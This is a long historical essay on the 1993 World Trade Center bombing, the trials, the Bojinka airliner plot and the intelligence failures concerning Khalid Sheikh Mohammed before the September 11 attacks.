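# The 1993 World Trade Center bombing and why it did not prevent the September 11 attacks

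## The 1993 bombing, the trials and the eight years that followed

On 26 February 1993 a small group of men left a van full of explosives in the underground garage of the World Trade Center, whose two 110-storey office towers stood at the southern end of Manhattan. The explosion killed six people and injured more than a thousand, but both towers remained standing. The police work was fast and, by the usual measures, successful. Within five years juries in New York had convicted six of the seven men whom the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) lists as the plotters, including the organiser, Ramzi Yousef. On 11 September 2001 hijackers from al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's organisation, flew two airliners into the same towers and destroyed them. Nearly 3,000 people died that day in New York, at the Pentagon and in a field in Pennsylvania.

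Yousef's uncle, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed (KSM), connects the two attacks. He sent Yousef some money before the 1993 bombing, and in 1994 and 1995 they worked together on the Bojinka plot, a plan to blow up about a dozen American airliners over the Pacific. The plot failed after a fire in Yousef's apartment in Manila. KSM remained free after Yousef went to prison, and in 1996 he took a new proposal to bin Laden. That proposal developed into the September 11 attacks, which al Qaeda called the planes operation.

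### The bombing

The plan dated from the spring of 1992, when Yousef met Ahmad Ajaj at a training camp on the border of Afghanistan and Pakistan. Ajaj had left Texas to learn bomb-making. *United States of America v. Ramzi Ahmed Yousef* (2003), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld Yousef's convictions, traces their journey from the camp to New York. They landed at John F. Kennedy airport in September 1992 and pretended to be strangers. Inspectors found bomb-making manuals in Ajaj's luggage and arrested him. Yousef, who had an Iraqi passport and no visa, asked for political asylum. The inspectors let him go because the detention centre was full, according to *Terrorism-Related Cases* (Reagan, 2008), a collection of case studies for federal judges.

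Yousef settled in Jersey City, across the Hudson River from Manhattan, and gathered helpers. Mohammed Salameh rented the van, and Eyad Ismoil, who came from Dallas four days before the attack, drove it. Mahmoud Abouhalima, Abdul Rahman Yasin and Nidal Ayyad, a chemical engineer, helped with the materials. According to Reagan, FBI agents had watched Salameh, Ayyad and Abouhalima shooting at a public rifle range on Long Island in July 1989. In the months before the bombing, the New York terrorism task force was following Islamic fundamentalists in the city, and the FBI later acknowledged in *First Strike* (2008) that its investigators had come "tantalizingly close" to the planners.

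The bombing took about four months to plot and was financed from a bank account of less than $10,000, according to court testimony summarised in CBS News' *1st Trade Center Attack* (2003), an Associated Press report for the tenth anniversary.

The bomb went off at 12:18 on a Friday afternoon. The authorities at first took it for an accident, because an attack of this kind on American soil was so far outside anyone's experience. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes a hole seven storeys high and an FBI agent at the scene who thought the low number of deaths was a miracle. The Second Circuit put the property damage at more than $500 million.

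Yousef later told investigators that he meant the bomb to topple one tower so that its debris would knock down the other, as the FBI recounts, and he said that he had hoped to kill 250,000 people. That figure reflects his wishes more than the actual danger, since roughly 50,000 people were in the whole complex that morning. Judge Kevin Duffy, who presided over the trials, gave a lower estimate when he sentenced Salameh, saying that as many as 10,000 people could have died if the bomb had been positioned differently (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Duffy was not an engineer, and he was not presenting a structural analysis. But even if his estimate was much too high, the bombing was far more dangerous than its six deaths suggest.

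Yousef did not consider the matter settled either. According to the 9/11 Memorial's *1993 World Trade Center Bombing Investigation*, when a helicopter carried him past the towers on his way to custody in February 1995, an FBI agent pointed out that they were still standing. Yousef answered that they would not be if he had had enough money.

### The van, the deposit and the arrests

Two days after the explosion, investigators in the garage found pieces of a vehicle that had been blown apart from the inside. Joe Hanlin, an explosives officer at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), recovered a vehicle identification number from the pieces, according to the ATF's *First World Trade Center Bombing*. The FBI matched the number to a Ryder van from a rental office in Jersey City. Salameh had rented the van on 23 February and reported it stolen on 25 February, the day before the attack.

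He then kept asking the rental office to return his $400 deposit while agents were tracing the van to that same office. The FBI made arrangements with the staff and arrested him when he returned to collect the money on 4 March, six days after the bombing.

People remembered the story of the deposit. Raymond Kelly, New York's police commissioner in 1993 and again in 2003, told the Associated Press, in remarks carried by CBS News, that the arrest "was a sigh of relief" and left a sense of "an ad hoc group of amateurs". Kelly was speaking after September 11, and hindsight may have sharpened his memory, but the 9/11 Commission came to much the same judgement about the public at large. Although prosecutors had put Yousef's technical skill before the jury, the public remembered "stupid Salameh" going back for his money.

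After Salameh's arrest, a telephone number he had left with the rental office led agents to an apartment, and a tip from a storage firm employee led them to a unit full of chemicals on 5 March. The same day, *The New York Times* received a letter in which a "Liberation Army, Fifth Battalion" claimed the bombing, demanded that the United States end its aid to Israel and threatened further attacks if it did not. Agents arrested Ayyad on 10 March, and the FBI matched his DNA to saliva on the letter's envelope. Abouhalima had fled to Egypt, where the authorities detained him on 13 March and sent him back. Ajaj had been in prison for his false passport during the attack. He was released on 1 March, three days after the explosion, and was back in custody on 9 March.

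FBI agents questioned Yasin but released him because they thought the evidence was too thin, and he flew to Jordan. Prosecutors later indicted him, but he has never stood trial. The case against another suspect, Bilal Alkaisi, was weak enough that prosecutors accepted a guilty plea to an immigration offence, for which he served 20 months.

The address on Salameh's driving licence gave investigators a second line of inquiry. It belonged to Ibrahim el-Gabrowny, who associated with followers of Omar Abdel Rahman, a blind Egyptian cleric who preached in Brooklyn that Muslims had a religious duty to fight the United States. An Egyptian court had earlier acquitted Abdel Rahman of charges over the assassination of President Anwar Sadat. Emad Salem, an FBI informant, had been building ties with the cleric's circle since 1991. In the spring of 1993 he learned of what writers on the case call the landmarks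 plot, a plan to bomb the United Nations, two road tunnels under the Hudson and other New York sites. Salem led the plotters to a safehouse that the FBI had wired for surveillance, and in June 1993 agents arrested Abdel Rahman and his associates.

### The trials

Salameh, Ayyad, Abouhalima and Ajaj went on trial in Manhattan in the autumn of 1993. The court sent out 5,000 extra jury summonses to find a panel. Over six months, the prosecutors called more than 200 witnesses and showed the jury over 1,000 exhibits, according to Senate testimony that two of them gave in 1998. On 4 March 1994, a year to the day after Salameh's arrest, the jury found all four men guilty on every count.

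Judge Duffy sentenced each of them to 240 years. According to Reagan, he combined the 180 years that the six dead could together have expected to live with 60 years for two counts of assault on a federal officer. In *United States v. Salameh* (1998), the Second Circuit upheld the convictions but sent the case back for resentencing, because the men had no lawyers at sentencing and had not properly waived their right to them. In 1999, Duffy imposed new terms of about 108 to about 117 years. The appeals court upheld those on 6 August 2001, five weeks before the September 11 attacks. Salameh kept litigating for decades, and a federal judge denied his request to set aside his sentence in May 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *World Trade Center Bomber Loses Request to Set Aside Sentence* (2023).

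Abdel Rahman and nine others stood trial separately before Judge Michael Mukasey. The charges included seditious conspiracy, an agreement to make war on the United States or to oppose its authority by force. Abdel Rahman received a life sentence. The Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Omar Ahmad Ali Abdel Rahman* (1999) concerns the judgment of 17 January 1996 in that case.

Yousef, who organised the bombing, flew to Pakistan within hours of the explosion. The FBI knew his name within weeks, a grand jury indicted him on 31 March 1993, and the government offered a $2 million reward, but he remained free for almost two years while four of his helpers were on trial or in prison. In August 1994 he entered the Philippines under an alias and began to prepare the Bojinka plot, which would have killed far more people than the 1993 bombing. Police in Manila found his apartment in January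 1995, but he fled the country. Pakistani and American agents, acting on a tip from one of his associates, seized him in Pakistan the following month. (Court records give the date as 7 February, while the 9/11 Memorial gives 5 February.)

In September 1996 a jury convicted Ramzi Yousef, Abdul Hakim Murad and Wali Khan Amin Shah over the Bojinka plot. In November 1997 another jury convicted Yousef and Ismoil for the World Trade Center bombing. Judge Duffy sentenced Yousef in January 1998 to life imprisonment plus 240 years.

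### KSM, bin Laden and the agencies

After those verdicts, few wanted men seemed to remain at large. Apart from Yasin, the most important was KSM, who had never been a defendant in the World Trade Center case. He was living in Qatar when American prosecutors obtained an indictment against him in January 1996. He disappeared before anyone could arrest him, and the 9/11 Commission judged that a Qatari government official had probably warned him.

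Bin Laden, the son of a rich Saudi construction family, founded al Qaeda in the late 1980s among the foreign volunteers who fought the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Nobody has established that he ordered or paid for the 1993 bombing, but Yousef's last refuge in Pakistan was a guest house for Afghan war veterans that bin Laden financed, according to CBS News. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the trials of the 1990s did not bring bin Laden's network to the attention of the public or of policymakers.

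Four American institutions recur in accounts of these years. The FBI investigated terrorism inside the United States and, from 1986, attacks on Americans abroad. It worked through 56 largely independent field offices, and the New York office led on the World Trade Center case and later on bin Laden. The US Attorney for the Southern District of New York, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, brought the cases to court. The Counterterrorist Center, set up within the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in the mid-1980s, brought together officers from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies to work on international terrorism. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote the security rules for civil aviation, but in 2001 the airlines ran the checkpoints that screened passengers and bags, usually through contractors. The FAA had no part in the 1993 case but is included here because the next plots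 used aircraft.

### From 1993 to 2001

- 26 February 1993: the bomb explodes beneath the World Trade Center.
- 4 March 1993: the FBI arrests Salameh at the rental office.
- 24 June 1993: FBI agents raid the landmarks plotters' warehouse in Queens.
- 4 March 1994: a jury convicts Salameh, Ayyad, Abouhalima and Ajaj.
- 11 December 1994: a test bomb that Yousef planted on a Philippine Airlines flight kills one passenger.
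- 6 January 1995: a fire in Manila exposes the Bojinka plot.
- 7 February 1995: Pakistani and American agents capture Yousef.
- 1 October 1995: a jury convicts Abdel Rahman and nine others.
- January 1996: prosecutors in Manhattan obtain an indictment against KSM, who escapes.
- 1996: KSM puts his proposal to bin Laden in Afghanistan.
- 5 September 1996: a jury convicts Yousef, Murad and Shah over the Bojinka plot.
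- 12 November 1997: a jury convicts Yousef and Ismoil of the World Trade Center bombing.
- February 1998: bin Laden publicly calls on Muslims to kill Americans anywhere in the world.
- June 1998: a grand jury in Manhattan indicts bin Laden in secret.
- 7 August 1998: al Qaeda bombs the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and kills 224 people.
- Late 1998 or early 1999: bin Laden approves the planes operation.
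- January 2000: the first two hijackers arrive in California.
- 12 October 2000: al Qaeda bombs the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen and kills 17 sailors.
- 11 September 2001: nineteen hijackers seize four airliners and destroy the World Trade Center.

### The inquiries

Most of what the public knows about the government's side of these eight years comes from three official inquiries, which differed in scope and in the evidence available to them. The first, the Joint Inquiry of the House and Senate intelligence committees, ran from February to December 2002. It examined the intelligence agencies, including the FBI's intelligence work, and mostly left out aviation security, immigration and White House policy. The committees published a declassified version of the report in July 2003 with many passages blacked out, and a 28-page section on possible foreign support for the hijackers stayed secret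 until 2016. The inquiry finished before Pakistani and American officers captured KSM in March 2003, so it did not have his account of how the plan began.

Congress and the President created the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States (the 9/11 Commission) in November 2002. Its scope was much wider than the Joint Inquiry's and included diplomacy, border control, terrorist finance, aviation and Congress's own oversight. Its five Republican and five Democratic members published their report without dissent in July 2004, after reviewing more than 2.5 million pages of documents, interviewing more than 1,200 people in ten countries and hearing 160 witnesses in public (9/11 Commission, 2004). The commission acknowledged that it had built on the Joint Inquiry's work.

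The commission also had access to reports of KSM's interrogations, which need to be treated with some care. The CIA had waterboarded him in the month of his capture, and the commissioners could submit questions but could not speak to him or his interrogators. The account of the plot's origins is reliable where other records corroborate it (dates of travel, money transfers, the files on Yousef's laptop), but the account of what KSM and bin Laden said to each other in 1996 rests largely on KSM's word.

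The CIA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, had the narrowest brief. The Joint Inquiry had asked him to determine whether any CIA officers should be held personally accountable for failures before the attacks. His staff could examine the agency's files in depth and interview its people, but they were not asked to judge the FBI, the FAA or the White House. He finished in June 2005. The CIA released an executive summary in August 2007, after Congress required it by law, and did not publish the full report until June 2015, with many passages blacked out.

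All three inquiries were made in hindsight, which makes earlier clues easier to see than they were at the time. That is a reason to test their conclusions against what officials knew in 1993, 1995 or 1998, especially conclusions about the bombing, because it had the same target. Why did a failed attempt to destroy the World Trade Center, and then a second large plot by the same organiser and his uncle, not lead the United States to prevent the September 11 attacks? When an AI system attempts something harmful and fails, the people who build and oversee it similarly have to ask whether finding and fixing the immediate fault is enough.

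There are four main explanations for why the 1993 bombing did not lead the United States to prevent the September 11 attacks. One is that criminal prosecution made the matter seem settled too early. Another is that officials failed to imagine the attack. A third is that the agencies could not change quickly enough, even where people inside them saw the need. The last is that the 1993 bombing gave little warning of 2001, even though the connection looks obvious now.

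## The Bojinka plot and what investigators made of it

KSM had only a small part in the 1993 bombing. He and Yousef often spoke by telephone in the autumn of 1992, while Yousef was building the bomb, and that November he wired $660 from Qatar to Salameh's bank account. According to *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, Yousef's sudden notoriety inspired KSM, his uncle, to start planning attacks on the United States. KSM was a mechanical engineer with an American degree who worked at Qatar's Ministry of Electricity and Water. He first helped plan a terrorist operation in 1994, when he went with Yousef to the Philippines.

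### Manila in 1994

The two men shared an apartment in Manila that summer. They bought chemicals and other materials, and flew to Hong Kong and Seoul to study flights that continued to the United States. They also planned to assassinate President Bill Clinton during his November visit to Manila and to smuggle bombs onto cargo aircraft bound for the United States. KSM left the Philippines in September and met Yousef again in Karachi, where they recruited Wali Khan Amin Shah, whom KSM knew from Afghanistan. Yousef then returned to Manila without his uncle.

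Much of this comes from reports of KSM's interrogations. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Notes*, he also told his interrogators that "bojinka" was a nonsense word he had picked up at the front in Afghanistan, not Serbo-Croatian for "big bang", as newspapers had reported. The evidence for the airliner plan is better, because Yousef kept the plan on his laptop, with the flight numbers, departure times and aircraft types. Five men would carry bombs onto American airliners on Asian routes. The plan did not require any of them to die, because they would get off at the first stop and the bombs would explode on the next leg.

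Accounts differ on the number of aircraft. The 9/11 Commission and the Second Circuit, in its 2003 ruling on Yousef's appeal, both give twelve, while a Taipei Times report of 14 September 2001 gives eleven. The smaller number may come from the court record, in which eleven of the twelve flights were ultimately bound for American cities. Each aircraft could carry up to 280 people, or 3,360 on all twelve. Prosecutors put the likely deaths at 4,000, according to the Taipei Times. Even 3,360, which assumes full aircraft, is higher than the number of people who died on September 11.

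Yousef tested his bombs on the public. On 1 December 1994 he and Shah left one in the Greenbelt cinema in Manila, where it injured several people. Ten days later he boarded Philippine Airlines Flight 434, which flew from Manila to Tokyo via the Philippine city of Cebu. He planted a bomb in the cabin and got off at Cebu. The bomb exploded two hours after the plane left Cebu, killing one passenger, and the crew made an emergency landing in Okinawa. The trial judge, Duffy (1996), names the passenger as Haruki Ikegami in *United States v. Yousef*. The attack showed that the method worked, at least on a small scale, and that Yousef could get away afterwards.

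### The fire and the arrests

Abdul Hakim Murad, who was to plant some of the bombs, reached Manila in late December, and Shah returned under a false name. On the evening of 6 January 1995, about two weeks before the planned attack, Yousef and Murad started a fire while burning chemicals in their apartment. A security guard saw them running down the stairs carrying their shoes. When neighbours reported smoke, the two men told the guard that there was no fire and refused to let him in. After failing to reach the local police, he went back upstairs. This time Murad let him in and said they had been making firecrackers for a late New Year's party. The guard had the receptionist call the fire brigade, and the police arrived after the firemen had left.

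The Second Circuit judges thought that the plan might have succeeded if not for the fire. Avelino Razon, a Philippine police commander who had worked on security for Pope John Paul II's visit to Manila, gave his force more of the credit. He told reporters in 2001 that the investigation had begun with reports of threats to the Pope. The police did find photographs of the Pope in the apartment, five days before he was due to arrive, but according to the court, they had gone to the building because of the smoke.

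Officers searched the apartment and then waited in the lobby. According to the 9/11 Memorial's *Filipino Police Discover Plot and Crucial Evidence*, Murad came back for the laptop and tried to run when an officer approached him. While in custody at the building, he telephoned Yousef, who bought a ticket to Singapore and left the country about five hours later. Police traced Shah through a pager that Yousef had called and arrested him on 11 January. He escaped within a week, and Malaysian police caught him that December.

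The laptop contained the names of nearly everyone involved and a letter claiming responsibility for attacks that had not yet happened. The letter's author wrote as the "Fifth Division of the Liberation Army", almost the same name as on the letter that *The New York Times* received after the 1993 bombing, and made the same complaint about American aid to Israel. The new letter warned of retaliation "inside and outside America" and listed American nuclear sites among the targets. Within two years of the first attack, investigators therefore had written evidence that its organiser meant to keep attacking the United States.

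After the fire, Yousef went ahead with the cargo plan from Pakistan, although KSM claims to have advised him by telephone to hide. Pakistani officials and a US State Department agent arrested Yousef at a guest house in Islamabad on 7 February, and he confessed at length to the World Trade Center bombing on the flight to the United States. Some press reports placed KSM in the same guest house at the time, but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence for this. KSM had returned to his job in Qatar before the plot failed.

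### The trial

Philippine authorities handed Murad to the FBI on 12 April 1995. He told the agents on the aircraft that his part was to plant bombs on two flights between Singapore and Hong Kong, and that he believed others would bomb more flights. He said the purpose was to make Americans suffer for supporting Israel.

Murad's trial with Yousef and Shah began in Manhattan on 29 May 1996 before Judge Duffy. Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to destroy aircraft and to kill Americans abroad, among other crimes. They also charged Yousef over the bombing of Flight 434 and Shah with trying to escape from a New York jail that February. In July, TWA Flight 800 crashed off Long Island, and some journalists speculated that it was revenge for the prosecution. At the defence's request, the judge questioned the jurors about the crash. On 5 September the jury convicted the three men on every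 count. Yousef received a life sentence for the plot, and Murad received life plus 60 years.

Yousef argued on appeal that an American court had no authority over what he had done in Asia. The Second Circuit rejected this, partly because Congress had written the law on destroying aircraft to cover American airliners in flight anywhere in the world. Much of the case depended on which flights the men had chosen, where the aircraft were registered and where they were going. The laptop contained almost all of these details, but nothing comparable about another idea that Murad had mentioned to the police in Manila.

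### A plane into CIA headquarters

Murad was a pilot who had attended flight schools in New York, Texas, California and North Carolina. In his first taped confession in Manila, he mentioned an idea of crashing a plane into CIA headquarters in Virginia.

Fox News' *U.S. Knew of Suicide Hijack Threat in 1995*, written with the Associated Press in the year after the attacks, quotes a 1995 Philippine police report in which Murad would board an American commercial aircraft as an ordinary passenger, take over the cockpit and dive at the CIA building. He would use no bomb, and he was willing to die. In a police interrogation transcript from the same year, Murad said that he had suggested the building to Yousef, who replied, "OK, we will think about it."

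After the September 11 attacks, Philippine officials described a larger plot. Two days after the attacks, Razon said that Murad had been ready to fly a suicide mission and that there had been mention of about a dozen trained pilots for such attacks. But Razon had imagined a light Cessna loaded with explosives, and he said it had not occurred to him that an airliner would hit the World Trade Center.

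The American journalist Peter Lance published the most elaborate version in *1000 Years for Revenge* (2003). In that account, Murad confessed in February 1995 that he and Yousef had discussed flying hijacked airliners into several targets, including the World Trade Center, with Middle Eastern pilots who had trained in the United States. If Murad did say this, he described the September 11 attacks more than six years before they happened. The source appears to be Rodolfo Mendoza, the police colonel who oversaw Murad's interrogation and whom Lance interviewed in 2002. *Cover Up Chapter Eighteen* (Lance, 2007) treats this plan as a separate plot that the Justice Department knew about and left out of the 1996 trial.

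The 9/11 Commission found very little to support the claim. Lance gave its staff his copy of what appeared to be a 1995 Philippine police document. In it Murad talked of hijacking a commercial aircraft and crashing it into CIA headquarters, but he said the idea had come up in a casual conversation with Yousef and they had no specific plan. The commission saw no evidence from before September 11 that Murad had named any other target or mentioned the training of other pilots. The Philippine officer claimed to have passed the fuller story to American officials, but according to Lance he declined to identify them. The commission found no sign that anyone in the US government had written down or circulated that story.

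Fox News reports that Murad and Yousef discussed the Pentagon as well as the CIA. However, the same story wrongly describes Yousef being arrested and questioned in Manila, so it is weak evidence against the commission's finding. It is more useful on the pilots, reporting that Murad told police about roughly ten other Middle Eastern men whom he had met at flight schools or who were getting similar training, and that FBI agents visited the schools in 1995. If the story is right about this, Murad did talk about other pilots, and the commission presumably meant pilots who were training for an attack. None of the men's names matched those of the September 11 hijackers.

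Lance also objects to how the commission handled his evidence. Dietrich Snell, the staff member who interviewed him in March 2004, had been one of the prosecutors in the 1996 trial. By Lance's account, Snell took notes by hand, made no recording and declined to answer questions about the limits of the prosecution's evidence. A former prosecutor was a poor choice to look into what his own case might have missed. But Lance's broader allegations, which include a cover-up over TWA Flight 800, go well beyond what the documents show, and the 1995 paper he supplied supports the commission's narrower version of what Murad said.

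KSM's account falls between the two. He told interrogators that he and Yousef began to think about aircraft as weapons while working on the Bojinka plot, and that they speculated about striking the World Trade Center and CIA headquarters as early as 1995. He said he had learned from the 1993 bombing that explosives could be problematic and that he needed a newer kind of attack. He also said that he and Yousef took the idea no further at the time, and that he never discussed the planes operation with Murad, whom he regarded as a minor figure.

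KSM is not a reliable witness on Murad. He also claimed that Murad's only job in Manila was to bring $3,000 from Dubai, which the 9/11 Commission rejected because physical evidence and some of KSM's own statements placed Murad at the centre of the plot. But both men described talking to Yousef about flying a plane into CIA headquarters, Murad in 1995 and KSM after his capture in 2003. KSM's interrogators may have known of Murad's statement and prompted him. If they did not, the plotters were discussing the idea by early 1995, and the World Trade Center may already have been one of the targets.

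Murad later alleged that the Philippine police had tortured him to obtain his statements, and his lawyers tried to keep his confession to the FBI out of the trial on that ground. Judge Duffy found his testimony inconsistent and "not credible". Murad had not mentioned torture to the FBI agents on the plane, and he had told the person who examined him there that he had no injuries. A defence expert, Angela Hegarty, thought it most likely that the police had tortured him, but Duffy concluded that Murad had "bamboozled" her. The Second Circuit held that Duffy was entitled to discount her evidence.

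Duffy ruled that Murad had spoken freely to the FBI in April 1995 and that his confession would stand even if the torture had taken place. The ruling is less helpful in judging what Murad said in Manila, including his remark about the CIA. A man under torture may invent plots to satisfy his questioners, so the Manila statements should now be treated with caution. American investigators may not have considered this in 1995, since Murad had not complained to them.

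### What the investigators did with it

American investigators treated the case as a conspiracy to bomb airliners. A few weeks after September 11, Snell told the New York *Daily News*, in an interview that Lance quotes, that the suicide flight "was not something that we focused on". The investigators took Murad's statements seriously but concentrated on the plot against the twelve airliners, in which the bombers would leave the aircraft and escape. Snell saw the planned escape as a fundamental difference from the September 11 attacks.

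Other American officials, speaking anonymously to the Associated Press, called Murad's idea "half-baked" and said that it involved only a small single-engine plane. In the Philippine report, however, Murad spoke of a commercial aircraft. Robert Delfin, the head of intelligence for the Philippine police, insisted that his force had shared the information with the FBI. The American officials may never have received the detail about the commercial aircraft, or they may have misremembered it seven years later.

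Investigators had good reason to concentrate on the bombs in 1995. The airliner plotters had a list of flights and working explosives, and they had already killed one person. Only an accident had stopped them, two weeks before the planned attack. Shah was missing for most of that year, and Murad believed that others were ready to bomb more flights. The suicide flight was only an idea that one prisoner had mentioned, and he said himself that there was no plan. The FBI investigated the flight schools, the part of his story it could check, and found no evidence that anyone else there was plotting an attack. Prosecutors would also have had little to charge, because a conspiracy requires an agreement and Yousef had agreed only to think about the idea.

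But after the flight-school interviews produced nothing, the officials took no further action on the undeveloped idea. Laura Flynn, an assistant manager at one of the schools, in Schenectady, New York, recalled that the agents who came in 1995 mentioned a bombing plot but not a suicide hijacking. Flight-school staff, who were best placed to notice a suspicious student pilot, therefore did not know what to look for.

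The investigators had also judged the idea by how far the plan had progressed, which left out the record of the people discussing it. Yousef had tried to bring down the World Trade Center and then, within two years, had prepared to destroy a dozen airliners. If Lance is right, his associates had not given up on the towers either. Lance cites a *New York Times* story of April 2004 in which Snell recalled one of the 1993 conspirators threatening the towers with the words "We're going to get them", and he says that Murad told the authorities that the group meant to return and finish the job. Such a threat is far from a plan, but from this group it was a reason to ask what they might try next and who was still free to try it.

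KSM was still free, having escaped from Qatar before American officials could arrest him. In mid-1996, by his own account, he met bin Laden in the Afghan mountains at Tora Bora and described the 1993 bombing, the Bojinka plot and the cargo plan. Bin Laden showed some interest in using a suicide operative for the cargo attack. KSM also proposed training pilots to crash planes into buildings in the United States. The Bojinka trial in New York ran from the end of May to early September that year, so he probably proposed this at about the time prosecutors were telling the jury how the bombers had planned to get off the planes.

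The Manila investigation continued after the verdicts and led to at least one other person of later importance, the Indonesian militant known as Hambali. The 9/11 Commission cites an FBI report from that investigation, dated 23 May 1999, on Hambali, who had helped to found a Malaysian company run by a close associate of Shah. Around the end of 1999, at KSM's request, Hambali arranged lodging in Kuala Lumpur for Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became the first two September 11 hijackers to enter the United States. Hambali later insisted that he had joined the company's board only as a formality. His name on a list of founders gave investigators a connection between the Bojinka plotters and a man who was still active, but it would not have revealed the planes operation.

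## The view that criminal prosecution closed the question too early

The jury that convicted Salameh and three others in March 1994 had to decide whether those four men took part in the bombing, not who else might attempt another attack or how. That limit is proper in a trial, but the 9/11 Commission thought it did lasting harm beyond the courtroom. The commissioners called the investigation and prosecution "superb" but argued that this success hid the need to find out how far the new threat extended.

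### What a trial leaves out

The argument starts from the purpose of a criminal trial, which is to prove the defendants' guilt. In this case the FBI had evidence that went well beyond the defendants. Ajaj's belongings pointed to Khaldan, the training camp he had attended, as the place where the plot, or several plots, began. He and Yousef had discussed American targets and assembled what the commission calls a "terrorist kit" of bomb-making manuals, advice on running operations, propaganda videos and false identity papers. Prosecutors used some of this material in court, but they could not present everything they had on people who were not on trial. They continued to investigate those people in the hope of prosecuting them later.

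The legal process gave no one the task of comparing the cases. The 9/11 Commission had in mind a comparison of practical matters, such as how terrorists entered the country, paid for things and operated once inside. In 1996 one jury heard how Ramzi Yousef had planned to bomb a dozen airliners, and in 1997 another heard how he had bombed the World Trade Center. Each jury had to decide whether he was guilty of the plot before it, and had no reason to ask what the two plots had in common or what his uncle, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, might have learned from them.

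The legal process was meant, in the commission's words, "to mark for the public the events as finished", and the verdicts made the system look stronger than it was. According to the commission, neither President Clinton nor his advisers, Congress or the press asked until later whether the procedures that had put Yousef and Abdel Rahman in prison would protect Americans from others like them. The story of Salameh's deposit added to the false confidence by making the bombers look like fools.

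The account of what trials do is hard to dispute. The claim about confidence is weaker because it rests on the commissioners' interpretation of the period, and the chapter includes no measure of what officials or the public believed. People may also have lost interest because the towers were still standing.

By July 2001, at least some officials were treating terrorism convictions as a warning rather than a reassurance. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes a meeting on 9 July at which 37 officials from 27 agencies and organisations discussed the security of federal buildings. The briefers told them that the recent convictions over the East African embassy bombings, and that of Ahmed Ressam, who had planned to bomb Los Angeles airport, were further reasons for "extreme vigilance".

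### The Kahane killing

Critics of the legal approach often cite a shooting in Manhattan more than two years before the bombing. On 5 November 1990, El Sayyid Nosair, an Egyptian-born follower of Abdel Rahman, killed Meir Kahane, a militant rabbi and former member of the Israeli parliament, after a speech at a hotel. The police soon described Nosair as a lone gunman.

Investigators had taken boxes of papers, many in Arabic, from Nosair's home in New Jersey, but nobody studied them properly until after the 1993 bombing. One notebook called for the destruction of the enemy's tall buildings and monuments. Nosair had also practised shooting on Long Island with Salameh, Ayyad and Abouhalima. Joint Inquiry staff reported in 2002 that the police and the district attorney had resisted calling Meir Kahane's murder a conspiracy because they wanted a quick resolution in a tense city.

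This fits the commission's point about evidence that points to other people, because the authorities had a suspect and a murder charge and saw no urgency in examining the papers. But it does not fit the point that success in court made officials complacent, because in December 1991 a state jury acquitted Nosair of the murder and convicted him only of assault and weapons offences. The police had also settled on a lone gunman long before the trial, so it is difficult to blame the trial for their narrow view.

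Federal prosecutors later used the same papers. In Abdel Rahman's trial, they charged Nosair as a member of a single conspiracy that included the Kahane murder, help for the 1993 bombers and the landmarks plot. The jury convicted him of the murder, and the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in 1999. The seditious conspiracy charge thus connected several attacks in one pattern, which the commission thought the legal process could not do. But the verdict came almost five years after the shooting, and the pattern covered only what the defendants had already done.

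### KSM as a fugitive

The CIA's treatment of KSM is a better test, because the agency's files show what officers knew about him and what they asked. In 1996, the year of his indictment, the Counterterrorist Center set up a separate unit for bin Laden and his associates. Managers did not consider KSM one of those associates, and left him to the Islamic Extremist Branch, which dealt with other Sunni militants.

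According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), the officers who had followed KSM then moved to the bin Laden unit, but his case stayed with their old branch. The six or seven people left there were also working on the crash of TWA Flight 800 and the bombing of Khobar Towers, an American military housing complex in Saudi Arabia. They organised several attempts to seize KSM in Qatar, all of which failed, and did no active work on him after January 1997.

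Late that year the centre gave KSM's case to its new Renditions Branch, which worked with the FBI to find indicted terrorists abroad and bring them to the United States for trial. It chose this branch because KSM had been indicted. As the 9/11 Commission points out, however, the branch was not an analytical unit. When reports arrived that were more useful for understanding KSM than for catching him, no unit was responsible for working out what they meant.

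From 1998, one officer in the branch tracked both Khalid Sheikh Mohammed (KSM) and Abdul Rahman Yasin, the 1993 suspect who had flown to Jordan. The officer put Yasin first because he had more information about him. Officially, KSM was one of the government's most wanted men, and the reward for him had risen from $2 million to $5 million by 1999. But the officer told the CIA Office of Inspector General that KSM was a low priority until September 11.

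The centre did try to find KSM. It sent out hundreds of cables asking for information, and the Inspector General's team thought the Joint Inquiry had understated this work. The Joint Inquiry had emphasised a cable from August 2000, in which headquarters wrote that traditional intelligence collection was "not our goal" in the operation against KSM. The team found a more innocent explanation, which was that officers in the field had warned that they could not trust their source to collect that kind of intelligence, and headquarters was replying that he might still help them find KSM.

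Even so, the team found that the questions in the cables about KSM's travels and meetings were meant to help catch him, not to establish his connections, intentions or methods. The Renditions Branch wanted to know where he was, but had "little apparent interest in who he was and what he might be planning".

The centre's analysts did not make up for this. Eight of the ten people the team questioned said no analyst was responsible for KSM. Between 1998 and the attacks, the analysts did not mention him in any finished report, the kind the CIA writes for policymakers and other agencies. One such report, in October 2000, surveyed Islamic terrorist networks in Southeast Asia but left him out, although he had prepared the Bojinka plot there.

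There was plenty to analyse. Four sets of reports stand out in the Inspector General's account and the commission's:

| Date | What the CIA learned | What its officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1998 | KSM was very close to bin Laden and had joined his organisation | Sent out a cable calling him a dangerous fugitive who could carry out further attacks |
| September 2000 | A man called Khalid al-Shaykh al-Ballushi was one of al Qaeda's most important members in Afghanistan | The bin Laden unit suggested that he might be KSM, asked for more, received nothing and dropped the matter |
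| June 2001 | "Khaled", a trusted lieutenant of bin Laden, was recruiting people to go to the United States and meet colleagues already there | The Renditions Branch doubted that KSM himself would travel there and reminded the field that it had the case |
| 28 August 2001 | KSM was also known as Mukhtar, a name that officers had been following since April in connection with possible attacks | The team found no reaction before September 11 |

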